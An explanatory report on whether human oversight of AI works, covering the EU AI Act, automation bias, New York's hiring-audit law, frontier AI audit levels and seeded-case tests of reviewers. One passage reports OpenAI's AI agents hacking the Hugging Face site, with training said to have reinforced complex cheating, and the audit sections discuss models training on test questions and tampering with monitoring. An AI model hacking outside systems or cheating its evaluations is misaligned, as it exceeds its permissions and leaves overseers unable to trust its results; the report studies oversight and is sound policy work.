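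The EU's AI Act requires much more than having a person present. Article 14 (reprinted in Langer, Lazar and Baum's 2025 paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*) covers "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

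Article 26 applies to deployers, such as a bank that buys the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also keep the system logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

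Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. The "support" that Article 26 requires might include enough time, but the article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system, but not that they notice when they should. Neither article requires companies to publish how well their reviewers perform.

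These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already in use before its deadline is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore avoid the duties for years by launching its lending system in November 2027 and making no significant changes to the design.

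The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. Companies therefore have no official test of whether their oversight is effective.

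### How the word "solely" rewards a nominal reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world and found that 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions.

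Suppose a bank's AI system refuses 10,000 loans a month. If no employee is involved, the bank has to fit one of the exceptions and usually has to let applicants ask for a human to reconsider. An employee who spent ten seconds confirming each refusal would need 28 hours a month. On a literal reading of the law, the bank would then avoid both requirements, even if the employee never changed a decision. A more careful reviewer would cost the bank more and bring it no extra legal benefit.

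The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's regulator said that Article 22 still applies if a human has only "rubber-stamped" a decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. Article 22 can therefore apply to the score even if a bank employee makes the final decision.

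Regulators still need a way to recognise token oversight. Green found that none of the policies requiring "meaningful" oversight defined it precisely. Some guidance suggests treating decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often, but that would make disagreement a target. A bank could meet the target by telling its reviewers to overturn one decision in twenty, whether or not those decisions were wrong.

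According to Wilson and colleagues, a planned EU AI liability law, since withdrawn, would have created a similar incentive because it excluded systems in which a human played a role.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for oneself. It can cause omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, where a person follows the system's advice despite contrary evidence.

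This can happen even when reviewers aren't lazy. If an AI system is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on every file will work for almost 17 hours, on average, for each mistake the system makes. A reviewer who always agrees with the system will be right 99% of the time. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that each success can raise people's trust more than it should, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct it.

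Many of the studies that Green reviews found this kind of deference. Police in London, for example, judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training can reduce automation bias, but some of it remains even when people are explicitly told to verify the output. Explaining how the system reached its answer can lead people to trust a wrong answer more. The AI Act's requirement that reviewers be able to stay aware of automation bias is therefore unlikely to be enough.

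People can also disagree with a system too often. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Green concludes that these overrides typically did harm.

Part of the difficulty is that organisations often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff at some task, and then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong. Making reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the system's answer can help, but this uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

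### Do reviewers improve the result?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone. Wilson and colleagues highlight that combinations did worse at making decisions but better at creating things, and that combining the two lowered performance where the AI was better than people but raised it where the AI wasn't.

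The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. Nearly all predate OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and all predate the models companies use now. Most tested older kinds of AI that don't generate text or images.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated follow-up to the 2024 review, also found that people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. If performance follows a bell curve, a typical combination would rank at about the 36th percentile of the better one's results. The 2024 review's estimate of this gap, 0.23, is within the new estimate's 95% confidence interval (0.18 to 0.52), and results varied greatly between studies, so the higher figure doesn't show that the problem has grown. Only 171 of the follow-up's 1,955 comparisons with people working alone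 also tested the AI alone, which is necessary to tell whether a reviewer improves on the AI's results.

These averages are discouraging for human oversight, because companies have the most reason to let an AI system make decisions in areas where it outperforms their staff. However, in many such experiments, a person takes advice from AI and then decides. A reviewer who steps in only when something looks wrong has a different job and might do it better or worse. An average score also barely reflects the value of a reviewer who lets small errors through but stops one disaster.

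Green's second objection is that weak oversight does harm by making people comfortable with bad systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about the program's errors and biases but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green replies that a program can't improve sentences if it isn't allowed to change them.

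Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval before starting. If a system needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Green gives good examples of officials citing human oversight to defend doubtful systems, but doesn't estimate how many of those systems the officials would otherwise have rejected.

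### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna could reject claims in batches without opening patients' files. A program called PxDx compared the code for each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and doctors could reject a claim this way if the two didn't match. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims through this process, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process helped it pay for routine procedures faster.

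The reviewers were qualified doctors, so Cigna could have described the process as medical review, but the doctors lacked time and information. Regulators expected an insurer's doctors to examine a case before rejecting it on medical grounds, which gave Cigna a reason to have a doctor sign each rejection even if the doctor did almost nothing else.

PxDx was a simple algorithm, closer to a lookup table than to a modern AI system, so the case isn't evidence of how well people review modern AI. The report didn't establish how many of the rejections were wrong. Some of the treatments may not have been covered by the patient's insurance, in which case a longer review would still have led to a rejection.

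### When AI produces more than people can check

A review process that once worked can become a formality as volume grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold.

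| Share of code changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages don't reflect the growth in volume. Of every 100 changes in early 2025, roughly 11 had no human review and 39 had a human review with a comment. By April 2026, there were 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025, and of those 310, about 99 had no human review and 65 had one with a comment. People were therefore writing more reviews, but about nine times as many changes went through without human review. The company could still have advertised a high rate of review by counting the AI tool's reviews.

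Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and there was no sign of extra bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. The missing human reviews may have been catching little, or the automated reviews may have replaced them well. Any damage could also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. They studied only one company, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools.

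Open-source projects show a less uniform decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the review rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may explain it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

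*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews, found no evidence that having AI review code too eliminates developers' difficulties with the volume. The interviews suggest that some developers turn to AI review because they are already struggling.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase "human in the loop" hides all these differences. Remotely operated robots have a real loop, in which sensors send information to a person whose instructions go back and change what the machine does. A system that scores loan applications has no such return path unless somebody builds one. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" is just kept informed, like a colleague who is copied into an email and doesn't have to act on it. A company can use the phrase in this weaker sense while its customers imagine that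 a person controls the system.

The paper advises anyone who meets the phrase to find out whether the person helps to train the system or checks its decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect. If the person takes part in decisions with no evident effect, the claim is likely to be humanwashing, according to the paper. A company could fail this standard even if its reviewers were excellent, because it had never tested them, but the UK's rules on green claims are just as demanding. The paper is an argument about language, so it doesn't show how common humanwashing is.

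A claim can also become false without anyone rewriting it. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach describes a tool that a company approves as a decision aid. Staff gradually defer to it until it makes the decisions and the reviewer's sign-off is a formality. The paperwork stays in order throughout, and the company ends up decoupling without having planned to.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues describe two broad ways to test whether human oversight meets the AI Act's requirements. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether reviewers have been trained and told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. Researchers can also run an experiment in which reviewers monitor the system for a set period, and record how many of its errors the reviewers notice and correctly overrule.

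A checklist takes little work, but a company can complete it without catching any more errors. Telling reviewers about automation bias would satisfy a checklist item, even though the bias persists after training. An experiment measures what reviewers achieve but requires specialists. Its results may not carry over from lending to hiring, and they may go out of date when the AI system or the staff change.

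An experiment also needs enough errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If the system gets 2% of its decisions wrong, researchers would have to recheck about 2,500 ordinary files to find 50 errors, unless they inserted some deliberately. Some harms have no agreed answer to check against. Several definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once, so researchers can't simply count the unfair decisions a reviewer missed.

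Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. This would work best if a regulator used the checklist only to fail companies. A checklist can show that oversight is inadequate because reviewers aren't allowed to overrule the system, but it can't show whether reviewers who are allowed to do so at the right moments. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its arrangement was the best possible.

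### What a nominal reviewer can still do

A weak reviewer may be better than none, partly because a name in the log gives a rejected applicant or a court somebody to question. But that person may be the wrong one. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green argues that the chief and the suppliers were more responsible, since they had chosen to use a system that the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time. A bank could reduce this problem by also naming the executive who decides how many files each reviewer gets.

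Reviewers may deter misuse too. If nobody else sees the decisions, a manager who wants the AI system to refuse everyone from a certain district can change a setting without telling anyone. With reviewers, the manager has to worry that one of them will notice the pattern and report it. Insiders supplied important evidence in several of the greenwashing cases, and a company that removes its reviewers has fewer potential witnesses.

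Even a quick look can catch gross errors. Someone who spends ten seconds on a file probably won't notice that the AI system misread a payslip, but might notice that it offered a student a €4 million loan. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. If a quick look costs €1, checking 10,000 decisions costs €10,000, and preventing one such loan could pay for years of checks. A bank with reviewers like these could honestly say that "an employee looks briefly at every decision to catch obvious mistakes", and its customers would know from this that nobody had read their payslips.

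## Audits of AI companies so far, and how tested audit designs would apply

A bank may truthfully say that its staff look briefly at every AI decision, but customers need someone outside the bank to confirm it. Outside audits of AI have a short and discouraging record. New York City made employers publish audits of their hiring software, but researchers found very few, and the city's enforcement agency missed most of the possible problems in the ones it checked.

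### New York's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for racial and sex bias. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The main result is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is

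*0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8*.

Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 to keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

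Employers that hadn't published an audit hadn't necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers used identical software, the one that said its recruiters' judgement counted for more would owe candidates nothing under this law. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score, so they can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer broke the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". The word "solely" in EU data protection law creates a similar incentive to claim that a human made the decision.

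The published audits probably make the tools on the market look fairer than they are. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, if not most, fell below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding it could be rational, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a bad ratio could help a rejected candidate win a much more expensive lawsuit.

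For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, because the city keeps no public register. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers or auditors had overwritten the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

Many audits also lacked demographic data for some applicants. Suppose that in the example above another 20 women didn't state their sex, and the tool rejected them all. The women's true selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio 0.67 instead of 0.8.

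The law also leaves open whether the auditor should examine only the software or the whole decision process around it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. An audit of the software alone would not show whether recruiters correct its mistakes.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The review was in effect a back-check of the regulator, and it shows that a public body can also do a superficial audit.

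Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the agency relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Even with a working hotline, candidates can't complain about software if they don't know it rejected them. The agency has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

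### What AI developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose AI models on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as where their training data came from. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

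Some of the fall came from changes to the index. The 2025 edition used new indicators and added some companies, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that it also set stricter standards for several indicators. But part of the fall reflected real drops in disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't.

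Five of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Like ESG ratings, the index rewards disclosure, so a developer with poor practices could score well by describing them fully.

Regulators have started to punish false claims about AI. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000. Delphia had falsely claimed that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, and Global Predictions had falsely claimed to be the first regulated AI financial adviser. The SEC compared what the firms said with what they did, as it had in its cases about sustainable funds. But both firms had exaggerated their technology, so the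 cases don't show how the SEC would treat a firm that exaggerated its human oversight.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a mass-casualty weapon. When they release a new frontier model (one of the most capable), they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false statements about whether they follow their framework. But neither SB 53 nor New York State's similar RAISE Act requires an independent audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

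### Illinois requires an auditor

Illinois went further in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act borrows much from California and New York, including disclosure of safety practices and protection for whistleblowers, and adds annual audits. The act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) says the audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer covered, and the maximum for later violations is $3 million.

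Illinois's AI safety law repeats two arrangements that caused trouble in sustainability reporting. The developer must hire its own auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and can therefore look for a lenient one. The auditor checks whether the developer follows standards the developer set for itself, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer that promises "appropriate human review" will therefore pass more easily than one that promises its reviewers will catch 70% of errors.

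Still, passing any audit requirement was difficult. New York's legislature had included one in the RAISE Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of developers of the most capable AI, so that readers know how much they can rely on an audit. Each level gives the auditor more time and access than the one before.

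| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Tests one system for a few weeks and largely trusts what the company says | The system has no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Spends months on interviews, internal records and repeating some of the company's tests | The company did what it described in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere, and sophisticated fraud |
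| 3: high | Monitors the whole company for years, with full access and payment from another source | The claims are highly likely to be true | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
| 4: very high | Verifies everything continuously, with several audit teams and surprise inspections | The claims hold even if the company is trying hard to deceive | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The researchers estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

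The levels would also be useful for claims of human oversight. At level 1, an auditor might read a bank's review policy, interview a manager and find nothing wrong. At level 2, the auditor could compare the policy with what reviewers do and repeat a sample of the bank's own tests of its reviewers. If the bank announced only that it had "passed an independent audit", customers couldn't tell which level of audit it had passed.

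An audit can also be accurate but cover the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. An example would be judging a bank by its mortgage reviews when it also freezes accounts automatically.

The researchers warn that rigid standards can turn audits into box-ticking that misses the real risks, partly because of Goodhart's law and partly because AI changes faster than standards do. If the standards are too loose, companies can shop for a favourable opinion and auditors can skimp on the work. The researchers propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods change. They also want an independent body to inspect the auditors, for example by having a second auditor redo an audit with the same access.

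In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to payment by the audited company. Insurers, business customers in high-stakes industries, or a fund run by a regulator could pay, or the whole industry could pay through a levy. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they see particular merit in payment by insurers or regulators.

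For human oversight, a regulator's fund looks safer. An insurer loses money if an auditor understates a risk it has insured, but it has little reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim. A hospital that needs a certificate to satisfy its own regulator might prefer a lenient auditor. A fund paid for by a flat levy avoids both problems, although New York's experience shows the regulator would also need competent staff.

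### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

Brundage and colleagues made eight recommendations, ranging from accrediting auditors to government purchasing. By late 2026, the clearest progress was on research and pilots. Brundage's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without letting Google see the questions. Google DeepMind (2026) compares this to an exam, which measures what students know only if they haven't seen the questions in advance.

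In the test described in MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI and Google agreed on the code that an encrypted part of a computer would run, then put their material into it. AVERI couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and Google couldn't see AVERI's questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used the same software to test the model with its own unreleased questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

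The pilot showed that secret tests of a commercial model are possible, but it fell short of the design. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed the proof that the right code had run. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score was published, so the public learned nothing about how safe the model was.

The Illinois act makes audits compulsory for large developers, a step the paper discusses without giving a specific plan. AVERI endorsed the bill. The paper had called for progress by the end of 2026 on payment models that don't make auditors dependent on the companies they audit, but the act lets developers hire their own auditors. Brundage has since suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Gujarat's pollution audits have worked this way since 2015.

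Companies can also influence what an outside review covers. In August 2026, three researchers published an independent review of how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' messages from about 1,300 transcripts. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. MINT Lab notes that OpenAI, in its own account published the same day, said training had reinforced complex cheating, so the excluded question was important.

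### Two teams with the same overrule rate

Auditors could adapt the methods that worked in Gujarat to test a claim that people oversee an AI system. Suppose two companies each have a team that reviews 10,000 AI recommendations a month and overrules 3% of them. Both companies can advertise that "experts review every recommendation and overrule hundreds a month".

An outside auditor now slips 200 seeded cases, deliberately wrong recommendations, into each team's work. Team A catches 150 of them and team B catches 30. The usual 95% margin of error for a detection rate *p* measured on *n* cases is

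*1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*,

so team A catches 75%, give or take 6 percentage points, and team B catches 15%, give or take 5. If 400 of the real recommendations are also wrong and the teams catch them at the same rates, the results for real recommendations are as follows.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overruled | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 300 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations let through | 100 | 340 |
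| Correct recommendations overruled | 0 | 240 |
| Wrong final decisions | 100 | 580 |

Team B does more damage than its detection rate suggests. Only 60 of the 300 recommendations it overruled were wrong, so it also overruled 240 correct ones. If each of those became a wrong decision, the company would have made fewer mistakes without reviewers. Team A never overruled a correct recommendation, which no real team would manage, but anyone who saw only the overrule rates could not tell the two teams apart.

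### How companies could game the numbers

Team B could easily inflate both its overrule rate and its review times, even if its reviewers noticed no errors. Rejecting another 300 recommendations at random would double the overrule rate. Review times would rise if reviewers left files open while doing other things, or if the company disabled the "confirm" button for the first two minutes.

A company can honestly raise its score on seeded cases by giving its reviewers more time or better information, but it can also cheat. Reviewers might recognise the fakes because the applicants have no credit history or all the files arrived on the same night. A manager who knows when the test is could double the staff for that month. Reviewers could also memorise old cases, much as the contractors in Texarkana taught children the answers to the final test.

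The choice of seeded errors also affects the score. Suppose a team catches 95% of gross errors, such as a €4 million loan to a student, but only 20% of subtle ones, such as a misread payslip. If three quarters of the seeded errors are gross, the team scores 76%. If only a tenth of the real errors are gross, the team catches 28% of all real errors. The company therefore has an incentive to choose the seeded errors itself, and an auditor who wanted to be hired again might make them easy.

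Reviewers could also score 100% by overruling everything, so the auditor has to publish the share of correct recommendations that reviewers overrule as well, which it can measure by checking ordinary files. Even an honest test may slightly overstate how well reviewers usually catch errors, because the extra errors could make them more alert. In the example, seeding raises the share of wrong recommendations from 4% to almost 6%.

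### Who should choose the cases and the auditor

The auditor should first recheck a random sample of ordinary decisions to find out what kinds of error the AI system makes, and base the seeded cases on those errors. The auditor can then copy old files, change the names, and spread the cases across the year without telling managers or reviewers which ones are fake.

Someone at the company has to know about the test, because a missed error must never reach a real customer. Software that the auditor controls could hold the list of fake cases and remove those cases after the review but before the company acts on the decision. In medicine, the auditor would also have to avoid delaying anyone's treatment.

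Brundage and colleagues recommend similar protections for tests of AI models. Companies would commit not to look at the questions or train on them, and auditors would add "canary" data, distinctive items that can later reveal whether a model has trained on the test. An auditor of human reviewers could mix a few old cases with new ones. If reviewers catch 90% of the old cases but only 40% of equally difficult new ones, they have probably seen the old ones.

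If the company picks the auditor, all these precautions depend on someone who wants the company's business. A regulator or an industry body should therefore assign the auditor at random and fix the fee, as in Gujarat.

A second auditor should then repeat a random share of the tests with 200 fresh cases. If the first auditor reported a detection rate of 75% and the second finds 55%, the 20-point gap is more than twice the 9 points that chance would normally explain. The reviewers may have got worse between the two tests, but an auditor whose results are repeatedly too high is probably making the cases easy or leaking them.

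### How similar is AI oversight to sustainability?

In both fields, buyers can't check what companies tell them, and companies have too much freedom over what to measure. Fund managers could define "sustainable investment", employers in New York can decide how much weight their software carries, and AI developers in Illinois will be audited against their own promises.

Human oversight of AI should be easier to measure than carbon credits, because a company can log every AI recommendation and the reviewer's response, and an auditor can retest reviewers with new cases. But the company could delete or edit the logs unless someone else holds a copy.

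AI systems also change much faster than forests. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that certificates lapse automatically when something important changes. If a bank updates its AI system every six weeks, an annual test applies to the version in use for about a ninth of the year. Spreading the 200 seeded cases over the year would only partly solve this. With about 17 cases a month, a monthly detection rate of 75% would have a margin of error of 21 percentage points. The bank would have to use more cases, or the auditor would have to concentrate them after each major update.

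Bad oversight of AI is also more likely to harm someone who can sue. A tonne of carbon dioxide that a project failed to avoid affects everyone slightly, but a wrongly rejected job candidate is an identifiable person who may have lost a salary. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have committed a civil rights violation if they use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, according to Washington Legal Foundation. They must also notify employees that they use AI for such decisions, although the state has postponed its detailed rules on how to do so. New York's Local Law 144, however, gives candidates no right to sue over violations.

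The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to improve their oversight, but also a reason to hide test results, as some employers in New York apparently did with their bias audits. Connecticut has tried to reduce this problem. From October 2027, employers there won't be able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming an automated tool, but courts may consider evidence that they tested for bias. This gives employers a reason to test, but those with bad results can still hide them because Connecticut doesn't require bias audits.
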